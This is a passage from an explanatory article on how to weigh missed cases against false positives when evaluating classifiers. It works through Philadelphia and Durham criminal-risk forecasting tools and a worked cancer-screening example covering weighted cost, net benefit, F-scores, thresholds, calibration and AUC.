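The researchers talked with officials several times about the cost of errors. The officials saw misses as very costly, but false positives didn't trouble them much. They thought the main loss from a false positive would be the price of extra services, which might help the person anyway, and that many of those flagged were likely to commit other serious crimes. "When pushed to quantify such judgements", the officials broadly agreed that a miss was 10 times as costly as a false positive.

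The researchers used a random forest, a model in which hundreds of decision trees vote on each case. They built in the ratio through some trial and error, changing the mix of positives and negatives in the trees' training samples until the model made about ten false positives for every miss.

| | Cases used to build the model | Separate test cases |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 137 | 147 |
| Misses | 185 | 198 |
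| False positives | 1,764 | 2,193 |
| True negatives | 27,914 | 30,652 |
| False positives per miss | 9.5 | 11.1 |

In the first column, only trees trained without a given case voted on it. Ratios between 7 and 12 changed the results too little for the officials to object, so the exact choice of 10 was not critical.

However, k compares how bad the two kinds of error are, while the number of false positives per miss compares how many of each a system makes. System A makes 9.9 false positives per miss and system B makes 198, regardless of how bad we consider a missed cancer to be.

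The difference matters in Philadelphia. If one miss were as bad as ten false positives, the department would have done better to flag nobody. On the test cases, flagging nobody would have meant 345 misses, as bad as 3,450 false positives. The model's 198 misses and 2,193 false positives were together as bad as 4,173 false positives. The model correctly flagged 147 people but produced 2,193 false positives, so it was worth using only if a miss was at least about 15 times as bad as a false positive. The officials may well have believed that, since they minded false positives so little and found the forecasts promising, but then their cost ratio was at least about 15, not 10.

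The probation department later added aggravated assault, robbery and sexual crimes to its forecasts of murder and attempted murder. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012), a report to the US Department of Justice, describes the models the probation department used for every new case from 2009. Its leaders again chose a cost ratio of 10 at first, although the forecasts now included crimes much less serious than murder. The resulting model flagged far more people than the department could handle, and the vast majority of them did not go on to commit a serious offence.

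The leaders had worked out that they could closely supervise about 15% of cases. After several more attempts, the researchers arrived at a model that flagged 15.7%, which the department installed in November 2011:

| | Serious offence within two years | No serious offence |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast high risk** | 7,112 | 11,700 |
| **Forecast lower risk** | 4,468 | 96,655 |

Barnes and Hyatt divide the 11,700 false positives by the 4,468 misses and call the result, about 2.6, the final cost ratio. This is again a ratio of error counts. It fell from 10 largely because the department was short of staff, not because anyone had concluded that a missed robbery or murder mattered only a quarter as much as before. An agency in this position would do better to record its cost ratio and its capacity separately, so that if it hires more officers, it knows which of the two has changed.

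Capacity also influenced what counted as a positive. Barnes and Hyatt explain that adding burglary to the list of serious offences, or looking five years ahead instead of two, would have made the high-risk group too large to manage unless misses were allowed to outnumber false positives, which the leaders considered unacceptable.

The right k also depends on what happens to the people a system flags. Those flagged in the homicide project became eligible for a special unit, where officers had fewer than 20 clients each and could offer therapy and help with health, literacy and job skills. Berk and colleagues concede that many people would find the number of false positives far too high to justify punishment or extra restraint. They also report that Philadelphia judges had asked for the same forecasts to help them decide on bail. A false positive could then keep someone who would have harmed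 nobody in jail for months, so the judges would need a much lower k than the probation department.

### Durham: what was 98% accurate?

Geoffrey Barnes, who worked on both Philadelphia projects, later built a similar model with the police in Durham, in north-east England. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART, was a random forest of 509 trees built from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. It forecast whether, over the next two years, a person under arrest would commit a serious offence (high risk), only less serious offences (moderate risk) or none (low risk). Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) explain in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that people with a moderate forecast could be eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that aimed to reduce reoffending without a prosecution.

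HART has an overall accuracy of around 63%, according to an article from the University of Cambridge. In the article, Barnes says the system is "98% accurate at avoiding this most dangerous form of error", which is rating as relatively safe a suspect who then commits a serious violent offence. The article does not say what the 98% is a percentage of.

It can be found in a thesis by Sheena Urwin, then Durham's head of criminal justice. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, ran HART on all 14,882 custody events from 2013, none of which had gone into building it, and compared the forecasts with the next two years. The figures are shares of all 14,882 events:

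| | Serious offence | Less serious offence only | No offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast high** | 6.26% | 10.01% | 2.23% | 18.49% |
| **Forecast moderate** | 4.88% | 32.53% | 13.55% | 50.95% |
| **Forecast low** | 0.73% | 5.81% | 24.02% | 30.55% |
| **Total** | 11.86% | 48.35% | 39.79% | 100% |

The correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right and add up to 62.8%, the overall accuracy. The bottom left corner shows the most dangerous error, in which HART forecast low risk and a serious offence followed. This happened in 108 events, which are 0.73% of the total and 2.4% of the low-risk forecasts. The other 97.6% of low-risk forecasts were not followed by a serious offence, which is the 98% figure before rounding.

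Other denominators give very different figures from the same table:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of all events without the most dangerous error | 99.3% |
| Share of low-risk forecasts not followed by a serious offence | 97.6% |
| Share of serious offenders whom HART did not rate low risk | 93.8% |
| Share of serious offenders whom HART rated high risk | 52.8% |

The 98% resembles the 99.8% that DERM's maker advertised, which was also the share of reassuring verdicts that proved correct. It needs the same comparison with doing nothing. If HART had rated everyone low risk, 88.1% of its forecasts would have avoided the most dangerous error, because only 11.9% of events led to a serious offence. HART's 97.6% is a substantial improvement on that. But HART rated just over half of dangerous suspects high risk, so the 98% is not the share of them it recognised. It put another 41% in the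 moderate group, which could qualify for Checkpoint.

HART is further evidence that a ratio of error counts can't stand in for k. If only a high-risk forecast counts as a flag, there were 2.8 false positives per miss in the data used to build the model and 2.2 in the 2013 data. By that measure the tool had become less cautious, but Urwin concludes that it had become more cautious, partly because the ratio of the two most extreme errors (high-risk forecasts followed by no offence to low-risk forecasts followed by a serious offence) rose from 2.2 to 3.1. The model and the costs built into it were the same for both datasets, and only the suspects differed. A tool with three categories also has six kinds of error, and a single k can't represent how much worse it is to rate a future serious offender low than moderate.

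Urwin's thesis also shows how hard it is to infer k from past practice. For 888 custody events in late 2016, officers made their own forecasts without seeing HART's. They rated 6.4% of suspects high risk, compared with HART's 15.1%, and put 63.5% in the moderate group. Urwin suggests that the officers were unsure, and that a moderate rating protected them from a serious mistake in either direction. If so, their forecasts reflect a wish to avoid blame more than a view of the relative harm of the two errors, and the low number of high-risk ratings does not show that they minded misses less than HART's designers did.

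Durham stopped using HART in September 2020. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) attributes this to the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model in line with ethical and legal oversight. In a comparison based on arrests between September 2016 and October 2017, HART was right 53.8% of the time and custody officers 52.2%. Thompson also reports that HART had identified 89.8% of those who returned for a serious offence as high risk, against 81.2% for the officers. The officers' figure is hard to reconcile with their rating only about 6% of suspects high risk, unless serious offences had become much rarer than in 2013. Perhaps it also counts moderate ratings as successes. As with the 98%, readers need to know the denominator and the definition of success before relying on either number.

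### Objections to a single ratio

Some people deny that k exists. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that any such factor implies that a patient's death can be weighed against the healthcare system's efficiency, which they call ethically controversial. A health service might reasonably refuse to say that one missed cancer is exactly as bad as 50 needless examinations.

A service that refuses to name a ratio still makes the comparison, though. If it chooses the most accurate system, it has set k to 1, because accuracy weights both errors equally. If it chooses A over B, it has judged it better to miss 150 more cancers than to give 7,920 more people a false positive. To make that choice, it only needs to judge whether one miss is worse than about 53 false positives, which is much easier than setting an exact ratio.

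This reply is weaker for harms that people think should be limited rather than weighed against benefits. Someone may accept that courts will make mistakes and still think that some number of wrongful imprisonments would be too many, however many crimes were prevented. A cost ratio can't express that view, though a separate cap on the false positive rate can.

A more practical worry is that the people who bear the false positives rarely choose the cost ratio k. In cancer screening, each person screened could be a miss or a false positive, and so has reason to care about both. In Philadelphia and Durham, the agency sets the ratio, but misses harm the victims of crime and false positives harm suspects or people on probation. Agencies also have their own reasons to fear misses, since an official can expect headlines after missing a murderer but not after keeping someone under close supervision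 for a year needlessly. Berk and colleagues note that judges and parole boards have been extremely sensitive to crimes by people under supervision since the case of Willie Horton, a convicted felon, became an issue in the 1988 presidential election.

Berk and colleagues reply that officials have always made such forecasts by intuition, with error rates that nobody measured, whereas a statistical forecast is at least "transparent and debatable". It is so only if the agency publishes the ratio and its reasons, and outsiders can challenge them. Oswald and colleagues propose ALGO-CARE, a checklist that includes questions about whether a police force can justify its percentages of false positives and misses, and why it should be more cautious about misses if it is. These are good questions, but a force that answers them alone is still setting the ratio for other people. It could also put the question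 about k to victims' groups and to people who have been through custody. Even if both sides accept a ratio, most of the false positives could fall on one ethnic group, which is a separate problem of fairness.

If the answers differ, it is most honest to state a range. Lombardo and colleagues show how to average a system's score over all plausible cost weights, giving the likelier ones more influence. When the range is narrow, the average is almost the same as the score at its midpoint, so arguing about the exact value gains little. When the range is wide, such as when one group says 5 and another says 95, an average near 50 represents neither group, and it is more useful to report whether the two values would lead to different choices of system.

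Finally, errors of the same kind can differ greatly in cost. Urwin examined three of the 108 cases in which HART forecast low risk and the police later recorded a serious offence. The police had arrested one suspect for rape, another for arson and grievous bodily harm, and the third for sexual offences involving a child. They took no further action in two of the cases and a court acquitted the suspect in the other, so these misses could be anything from a grave crime to no crime at all. False positives also vary in cost. When Barnes and Hyatt followed people who started probation in 2001, 45% of those whom the latest model rated high risk had committed a new serious offence within eight years. Some who counted as false positives after two years had offended later.

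Where the cost of each case is known, the remedy is to give each case its own k. In Elkan's example of card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, refusing one brings a benefit worth $20, refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance and approving one earns 2% of the amount. The ratio for a payment of x dollars is therefore

k = (x + 20) / (20 + 0.02x)

which is about 2 for a $20 payment and about 25 for a $1,000 payment. A bank can calculate this for every transaction, because it knows the amount before it decides.

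A hospital usually can't do the same, since it doesn't know in advance how dangerous a particular cancer will be. It has to use an average cost, which often works well enough. Lombardo and colleagues compared a score based on average costs with the true total cost when costs varied from case to case, and the two were closely aligned in almost all the scenarios they examined.

The average ratio is misleading when the cases a system misses are not typical. Suppose half the cancers in the screening example are aggressive and half are slow-growing, and that missing an aggressive one is as bad as 90 false positives, while missing a slow-growing one is as bad as 10. The average is 50, which would make system A's 200 misses as bad as 10,000 false positives. But they are as bad as 5,200 if 160 of the missed cancers are slow-growing, and 14,800 if 160 are aggressive.

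## Combining the errors into one weighted score

With a cost ratio in hand, the health service can turn each system's errors into a single figure:

weighted cost = false positives + k × misses

The unit is one false positive. At k = 20, system A's 1,980 false positives and 200 misses have a weighted cost of 1,980 + 20 × 200 = 5,980, so together they are as bad as 5,980 needless examinations. The ranking of the systems depends on k:

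| | False positives | Misses | Cost at k = 1 | Cost at k = 20 | Cost at k = 50 | Cost at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| System A | 1,980 | 200 | 2,180 | 5,980 | 11,980 | 21,980 |
| System B | 9,900 | 50 | 9,950 | 10,900 | 12,400 | 14,900 |

At k = 1, the weighted cost is the number of errors, so flagging nobody has the lowest cost, just as it has the highest accuracy. At k = 20, A's errors do slightly more than half as much harm as B's, but at k = 100, B's do about a third less harm than A's.

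### Where the ranking changes

The service doesn't need to know k exactly, because the best choice changes at only a few values. Two systems are equally good when their weighted costs are equal. For A and flagging nobody, that happens when

1,980 + 200k = 1,000k

k = 1,980 / 800 ≈ 2.5

and for A and B when

9,900 + 50k = 1,980 + 200k

k = 7,920 / 150 = 52.8

Each crossing point is the number of extra false positives divided by the number of extra cancers found. By the same calculation, flagging all 100,000 people is better than B only if a miss is worse than 1,782 false positives. So flagging nobody is best when k is below 2.5, A is best from 2.5 to 52.8, and B is best from 52.8 to 1,782.

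Committee members who put k anywhere between 5 and 40 can therefore agree to buy A. At the k of 50 from the invented cost table, A wins by only 3%. If a follow-up examination cost £470 instead of £500, k would be 53 and B would win.

The NHS counts for DERM, the skin lesion system, give a much wider margin. DERM correctly flagged 776 melanomas, with 5,973 false positives, so it is better than clearing every lesion if a missed melanoma is worse than about 8 false positives. It is better than flagging every lesion unless a missed melanoma is worse than about 456 false positives. Few people would put k outside that range, but dermatologists are a harder comparison for DERM than either of these policies.

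A crossing point is only as reliable as the error counts used to calculate it. If the service had measured B's sensitivity on only 100 positives, B's misses could be anywhere from about 16 to 113. Even if every other figure were exact, the crossing point between A and B could then be anywhere from 43 to 91. A service with a k of 20 could still choose A with confidence, because 20 is below that range, but one with a k of 50 could not.

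The counts must also reflect the prevalence in real use. On the evenly split test set of 2,000 people, A has 200 misses and 20 false positives, and B has 50 misses and 100 false positives. At k = 20, the raw counts give weighted costs of 4,020 for A and 1,100 for B, which wrongly makes B look better. Real screening has 99 negatives for every positive, so the service has to multiply the false positives by 99 before adding them to the weighted misses. If the cancer were twice as common, the value of k at which A and B have equal weighted costs would fall from 52.8 to about 26.

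### Weighted accuracy and net benefit

A weighted cost of 5,980 is hard to interpret without knowing that the service screened 100,000 people. The simplest remedy is to divide by the number of cases, which gives 0.0598 for A and 0.109 for B. Ferrer (2025) argues in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* that this kind of average, the expected cost, is more general and easier to interpret than the measures people use in its place. Ferrer also points out that the error rate and the balanced error rate (one minus balanced accuracy) are special cases of it.

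Wiggerthale, Haimerl and Reich (2026), in *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models*, object that an average cost has no fixed scale and changes with the mix of positives and negatives, which makes models hard to compare. This objection is fair for comparisons between different datasets, but it doesn't affect a choice between two systems tested on the same people.

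Weighted accuracy does have a fixed scale, from 0 to 1. Lombardo and colleagues define it in a way that amounts to counting each positive case k times:

weighted accuracy = (k × true positives + true negatives) / (k × positives + negatives)

Weighted accuracy is one minus the ratio of the weighted cost to the cost of getting every case wrong. It equals ordinary accuracy when k = 1. At k = 20, it is 95.0% for A, 90.8% for B and 83.2% for flagging nobody.

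In an example from Lombardo and colleagues, 20 of 100 cases are positive and a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive. A classifier that flags no cases is 80% accurate, while one that flags 15 of the positives and 30 of the negatives is 65% accurate. Weighted accuracy reverses this ranking, giving the first classifier 31% and the second 71%.

The main result of Lombardo and colleagues is a proof that the classifier with the highest weighted accuracy also has the lowest total classification cost, their term for the total cost of all decisions. The proof works because the cost of getting every case wrong is the same for every classifier tested on the same cases. It assumes that cost doesn't vary among misses or among false positives. When the researchers let costs vary in a simulation of customers leaving a company, weighted accuracy became unreliable if about 2% of customers or fewer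 brought in 60% or more of the revenue.

A further simulation in the same paper is less convincing, though the proof doesn't depend on it. The simulation appears to show that choosing a model by F1, recall or several other popular measures can lead to a very high error cost. But the researchers gave each simulated classifier a sensitivity equal to the square of its false positive rate. A classifier that flagged half of the negatives would find only a quarter of the positives, which is worse than flagging people at random. With classifiers this bad, flagging either everyone or nobody always has the lowest error cost, so the simulation mostly tests which of those two extremes each measure favours.

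Some scores with similar names apply the weights to sensitivity and specificity instead of to the counts. At k = 20, such a score is 20/21 of the sensitivity plus 1/21 of the specificity, which gives 80.9% for A and 94.8% for B. Flagging all 100,000 people would score higher than either, at 95.2%. In this score, one miss counts as much as 1,980 false positives, because there are 99 people without the cancer for every person with it, and this multiplies the intended ratio of 20 by 99.

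Medical researchers more often use net benefit, which Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, recommend after reviewing 32 measures. It starts from the cancers found and subtracts a penalty for false positives:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives / k) / all cases

At k = 20, every 20 false positives cancel out one true positive. System A has a net benefit of (800 − 99) / 100,000 = 0.00701, and B has (950 − 495) / 100,000 = 0.00455. A is therefore as useful as a system that found 701 cancers with no false positives, and B is as useful as one that found 455. Flagging nobody scores zero, so a negative net benefit means the service would do better to leave the system switched off. Flagging everyone scores −0.0395.

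The figures are small because net benefit cannot exceed the prevalence, which is 0.01 here. A net benefit of 0.007 is therefore excellent when 1% of people have the disease but very poor when half of them do.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* uses the same name for a variant that rewards true negatives instead of penalising false positives. With this variant, A scores 0.0565 and B scores 0.0541. The gap between the systems is the same, but flagging nobody no longer scores zero. Readers therefore need to check the definition before comparing values from different papers.

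### Measures with a hidden cost ratio

Weighted cost, weighted accuracy and net benefit always rank the same system best when calculated with the same k on the same cases. Other popular measures don't require choosing a k, but they still weigh misses against false positives at some rate. Liu and colleagues observe that each measure penalises errors differently, so a model with the same predictions can look highly effective on one and inadequate on another.

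For balanced accuracy, that rate is the ratio of negatives to positives. Here the ratio is 99, which is above the crossing point of 52.8, so B ranks first. Lombardo and colleagues show that balancing the classes minimises total cost only when k is close to that ratio. A service that believes k is 20 would buy the wrong system if it relied on balanced accuracy.

The F-scores combine precision and sensitivity. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that is low whenever either of them is low. Other versions have a parameter β (beta), which gives sensitivity more influence when it is above 1. In terms of counts,

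Fβ = (1 + β²) × true positives / ((1 + β²) × true positives + β² × misses + false positives)

System A has an F1 of 0.423 and System B has 0.160. People often choose F2 when misses are the greater worry, and A scores 0.590 on it while B scores 0.320. B scores higher than A only when β exceeds about 6.3.

It is tempting to read F1 as k = 1 and F2 as k = 2 or 4. None of these is right. To find the actual ratio, suppose a system finds one more cancer, and calculate how many extra false positives would bring its score back to where it was. The formula gives

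implied cost ratio = (1 + β²) / F − 1

where F is the system's current score. For A, F1 treats a miss as being as bad as 2 / 0.423 − 1 = 3.7 false positives, but for B the ratio is 11.5. The ratio falls as the score improves, and reaches 1 for a perfect system. There is no reason why a missed cancer should matter less because the system that missed it is better.

| Measure | Flag nobody | System A | System B | Cost ratio implied |
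|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.8% | 90.1% | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 89.0% | 92.5% | 99 |
| Weighted accuracy, k = 20 | 83.2% | 95.0% | 90.8% | 20 |
| Net benefit, k = 20 | 0 | 0.00701 | 0.00455 | 20 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.423 | 0.160 | 3.7 at A, 11.5 at B |
| F2 | 0 | 0.590 | 0.320 | 7.5 at A, 14.6 at B |

F1 avoids the accuracy paradox, since a model that flags nobody scores zero, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for data with few positives. But Van Calster and colleagues judge 32 measures by whether they reward correct probabilities, and by whether they either stick to statistical performance or properly account for the costs of errors. F1 is the only one that fails both tests. It may be good enough for a quick comparison during development, but nobody chose the ratio it applies between the two kinds of error.

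*Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) makes a similar criticism of scores for software that detects attacks, and proposes a score with an explicit cost ratio. This score equals the weighted cost per positive case. At k = 20, it is 5.98 for A and 10.9 for B. It has no upper limit, and according to the paper its value means little by itself, but it ranks systems correctly for whatever k the user enters.

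### A safety score that can reward higher costs

A score can include explicit costs and still rank systems wrongly. Petty (2025), in *Two Quantitative Methods for Measuring and Comparing the Performance of Binary Classifiers*, a presentation of research sponsored by the US Army, describes a "safety score" that Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020 for security applications. Each of the four outcomes has a weight that represents its cost, including the correct decisions:

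safety score = weighted correct decisions / (weighted correct decisions + weighted errors)

Petty improves the formula by calculating the counts from the error rates and the expected prevalence, so users can see how the score would change in other conditions. Petty also warns that the formula doesn't work when costs are zero. If correct decisions cost nothing, every system that makes an error scores zero, and a perfect system's score is zero divided by zero.

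A more serious problem is that the costs of correct decisions are in the numerator, so a higher cost raises the score. With the figures in the invented cost table, system A would cost the service £17.99 million in total and B £18.20 million. Yet the safety score is 0.53 for A and 0.63 for B, because B finds more cancers and the £12,000 spent on treating each one raises its score. Giving true negatives a token cost of £1 hardly changes either score. The formula makes more sense if the weights on correct decisions represent their value instead of their cost, but even then it doesn't apply a fixed k.

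Misses aren't always the worse error. Petty's sample weights come from the severity categories in a US military safety standard, with false positives rated catastrophic (0.90) and misses critical (0.09), so k is 0.1. Petty's example classifier recognises targets, and a k below 1 makes sense if a false positive could mean firing on something that isn't a target.

### How much the wrong ratio can matter

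Researchers often ignore the ratio. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, a 2025 study in BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making, examined 30 recent papers on medical classifiers and found only one that accounted for the costs of errors when judging performance.

The study then estimated how much this neglect could increase risk, using formulas to simulate the error rates of four classifiers. The researchers first set each classifier's decision threshold to the best value for a risk ratio of 1, where the miss rate and the false positive rate matter equally. They then raised the ratio to 10. Compared with using the best threshold for the new ratio, keeping the old one made the risk 98% higher for the strongest classifier and 196% higher for the weakest.

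The study's risk ratio is k multiplied by the number of positives and divided by the number of negatives, so it already includes prevalence. In the screening example, a risk ratio of 1 corresponds to k = 99, and a ratio of 10 corresponds to k = 990. At a ratio of 10, the weakest classifier's best threshold also flags about 96% of the negatives, so its risk is almost the same as that of flagging everyone. The 196% therefore reflects both a wrong threshold and a classifier that is hardly worth using when misses matter that much.

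The figure is smaller for the two screening systems. If the service bought A because it thought k was 10, but k was really 100, its weighted cost would be 48% higher than with B.

A tenfold mistake is plausible. Wiggerthale and colleagues explain that medical device makers often grade the severity of harm in steps of ten, because risk management guidance allows broad levels when exact figures are lacking. On such a scale, a missed cancer would be either 10 or 100 times as bad as a false positive. The first value favours A and the second favours B, so the service's choice of system would depend on rounding alone.

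The BMC study's score, weighted balanced accuracy, gives the same values as the weighted accuracy of Lombardo and colleagues. It is safer to calculate the score from its definition, because the simplified formula in *Risk-based evaluation* swaps sensitivity and specificity. At k = 20, that formula would give A 83.0% and B 94.2%, so the service would buy B by mistake.

### Why the error counts belong beside the score

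At k = 52.8, A and B both have a weighted cost of 12,540, even though one misses 200 cancers and the other misses 50.

The score can also improve while the error people fear most becomes more common. Suppose an update to system A cuts its false positives from 1,980 to 1,100 but raises its misses from 200 to 240. At k = 20, the weighted cost falls from 5,980 to 5,900. The service may accept that exchange, but it should know that 40 more people will have their cancer missed.

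The weighted score also leaves out workload. System B flags 10,850 people and A flags 2,780. If the hospitals can examine only 5,000, the service can't use B as designed, however large k is. *A Consequentialist Critique* says that accuracy and net benefit suit decisions that don't compete with one another. When the number of places is fixed, it recommends measuring precision and recall among the cases that would fill them.

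Readers may also disagree about k. Van Calster and colleagues describe discussions with clinicians from several countries about a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The clinicians' views on when to perform more extensive surgery correspond to cost ratios from 1.5 to 19. A surgeon at either end of that range would have little use for a single score at k = 9.

Developers can solve most of these problems by publishing the number of misses and false positives beside the score, along with the number of positives and negatives in the test. A reader can then recalculate the score for another k or adjust the counts for another prevalence. A score for one known k isn't enough, because many pairs of error counts produce the same score. Scores at two values of k would let a reader work out the counts, though publishing the counts is simpler. For example, A's costs at k = 20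 and k = 100 differ by 16,000, and dividing that by 80, the difference in k, gives its 200 misses.

A chart can help when readers have different situations in mind. Petty recommends cost curves, which Drummond and Holte described in 2006. The horizontal axis combines prevalence and the cost ratio, and the vertical axis shows each system's cost as a share of the worst possible cost. This share equals one minus the system's weighted accuracy. Each system with fixed error rates appears as a straight line, so a hospital can find its position on the horizontal axis and choose the system whose line is lowest there.

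## Choosing the decision threshold

Systems A and B have had fixed error rates so far, but few real systems do. Most give each case a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives.

A and B could even be the same model with two different thresholds. The lower threshold would flag 8,070 people whom the higher one clears, and 150 of them would have the cancer:

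| Score | People | With the cancer | Share with the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above both thresholds | 2,780 | 800 | 28.8% |
| Between the thresholds | 8,070 | 150 | 1.9% |
| Below both thresholds | 89,150 | 50 | 0.06% |

Choosing between A and B then means deciding whether a 1.9% chance of cancer is enough to flag someone.

### The cost-minimising rule

Let p be the probability that a person has the cancer. Flagging that person costs one unit if the cancer is absent, so the expected cost is 1 − p. Clearing the person costs k units if the cancer is present, so the expected cost is k × p. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

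k × p > 1 − p

p > 1 / (1 + k)

At k = 20 the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. It is 50% at k = 1, 2.0% at k = 50 and 91% at k = 0.1, the ratio in Petty's military example. People between the thresholds of A and B have a 1.9% chance of cancer, so at k = 20 the service should clear them. Flagging them lowers the weighted cost only if k is above 52.8, the value at which A and B have equal weighted costs.

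Elkan derives the same rule for any sensible cost matrix and points out that it can be right to treat a case as positive when it is probably negative. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. At k = 20, about 95% of the people who only just qualify for a follow-up examination don't have the cancer.

Experts who disagree about a threshold are in effect disagreeing about k. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* gives the example of tamoxifen, a drug that doctors offer to women at high risk of breast cancer. Different authorities recommend it above an estimated risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, which correspond to cost ratios of about 59, 49 and 32.

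Developers can also build k into the training data, as the Philadelphia researchers did. Standard learning methods are designed for accuracy, so they flag cases with an estimated probability above 50%. To get the effect of a 4.8% threshold, a developer would keep all the positives and only one in 20 negatives. Elkan finds that changing the balance of the training data in this way has little effect on several common methods, and recommends training on the data as they are and then moving the threshold. Developers can then also change k later without retraining the model.

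### Why the scores must be calibrated

The rule requires a probability, and a score between 0 and 1 isn't necessarily a probability. Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the people with a score of 0.2 have the cancer.

Suppose the service uses a threshold of 4.8% to apply a k of 20, but the model's low scores are all twice the true probability. The service would then flag people whose chance of cancer is as low as 2.4%, which is the right policy for a k of 41. If the scores were half the true probability, it would clear people with a chance of up to 9.5%, which is the right policy for a k of 9.5.

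Testers check calibration by grouping cases with similar scores and counting the positives in each group. Among 1,000 people scored close to 4.8%, about 48 should have the cancer. Even if exactly 48 do, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.6% to 6.3%, which corresponds to values of k from 27 down to 15. Few people score near 4.8% when the prevalence is 1%, so finding 1,000 of them requires a large test.

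Good calibration isn't enough to make a model useful. In the screening example, a model that gave everyone a score of 1% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* explains that when the threshold is known, a model doesn't have to be calibrated everywhere. It is enough that cases scored above the threshold have a true probability above it, and cases scored below it have a true probability below it. At a threshold of 4.8%, giving a score of 70% to people whose real chance is 40% doesn't change the decision.

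If the scores rank people well but aren't calibrated, developers can replace each score with how often the outcome occurred among people with that score. They can also try many thresholds on a separate set of cases and keep the one with the lowest weighted error cost. Elkan suggests this for naive Bayes classifiers, a simple type of model that usually ranks cases correctly but tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

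### Correcting a score for prevalence

Scores can be calibrated on a test set and still be far too high in use. If half the people in the test set have the cancer, a score of 0.90 means a 90% chance of cancer only in a population where half the people have it. The correction is simplest in odds, which are the probability of being positive divided by the probability of being negative:

odds in use = odds on the test set × (prevalence odds in use / prevalence odds on the test set)

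The prevalence odds are 1 on a half-positive test set and 1/99 at 1% prevalence, so the service has to divide the odds by 99:

| Score on the test set | Odds on the test set | Odds at 1% prevalence | Probability at 1% prevalence | Decision at k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.091 | 8.3% | Flag |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.040 | 3.9% | Clear |

The service could instead leave the scores uncorrected and raise the threshold to 0.83, which has the same effect. It must not apply the 4.8% threshold to the uncorrected scores, because it would then flag people whose chance of cancer is as low as about 1 in 2,000, as if one miss were as bad as 1,980 false positives.

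The right decision for a given score can differ between settings. In a clinic where 6% of patients have the cancer, an uncorrected score of 0.80 means a 20% probability of cancer, so the clinic should flag a patient whom the screening programme should clear.

Elkan's proof of the formula assumes that only the proportions of positives and negatives change between the test set and use, while the cases within each group stay similar. Adding positives from hospital patients with obvious symptoms would break this assumption, and the same problem arises when measuring sensitivity. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* also distinguishes diagnosis from forecasting. In diagnosis, a disease that is already present produces the signs that the model detects, and these signs look much the same however common the disease is. A forecast uses causes such as age. If a town has more cancer only because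 its residents are older, a model that uses age will already have given them higher scores, so the correction would count the difference twice.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

A developer who doesn't know k can compare all the thresholds on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, with one point for each threshold. The curve starts at 0% on both axes, where the model flags nobody, and ends at 100% on both, where it flags everyone. If A and B are the same model at two thresholds, its curve passes through A (2% false positive rate, 80% sensitivity) and B (10% and 95%).

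The slope of the curve shows when to stop lowering the threshold. In the screening example, one percentage point of sensitivity corresponds to 10 people, and one percentage point of the false positive rate corresponds to 990 people. At k = 20, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only while the slope is above 990 / (20 × 10) = 4.95. The slope is 40 between flagging nobody and A, but 1.9 between A and B, so A is the best of these points.

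The area under the curve, or AUC, reduces the chart to one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. Joining the four points in the screening example with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.956.

About 92% of that area comes from false positive rates above 10%, where the service would flag more than 9,900 people without the cancer. At k = 20, nobody would choose such a threshold. The model with the higher AUC can therefore be the worse choice. For example, another model might find 80% of the cancers at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 88% at 10%. Its AUC would be 0.926, which is lower than A's, but its weighted cost at k = 20 would be 4,990 with the stricter threshold, compared with 5,980 for A.

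The statistician David Hand raised a deeper objection to the AUC in 2009. If the scores are calibrated, the AUC is an average of the cost over many thresholds, weighted according to the model's own scores. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) explains that the AUC therefore uses a different relative severity of the two errors for different classifiers. The paper recommends the H measure, which averages over the same spread of cost ratios for every classifier in a comparison.

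The AUC also ignores calibration, because halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* shows how this can mislead, using predictions of which intensive care patients would die in hospital. The AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients, but the predictions were badly calibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly for white patients. The public sample was too small to tell whether the same is true of the full dataset.

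*Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) summarises the reply from defenders of the AUC, who argue that Hand's spread of cost ratios is itself a guess and that, under slightly different assumptions, the AUC is consistent without one. The AUC also doesn't depend on prevalence, and developers can use it before anyone has settled on k. *A Consequentialist Critique* accepts it for ranking people when places are limited and vary in number, as with intensive care beds. Even then, a hospital that can examine at most 5,000 of the 100,000 people has little reason to care how the model ranks the other 95,000. The AUC is a fair way to compare rankings early in development, but it can't show how much harm a system will do at the threshold its users choose.

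### Averaging over plausible cost ratios and prevalences

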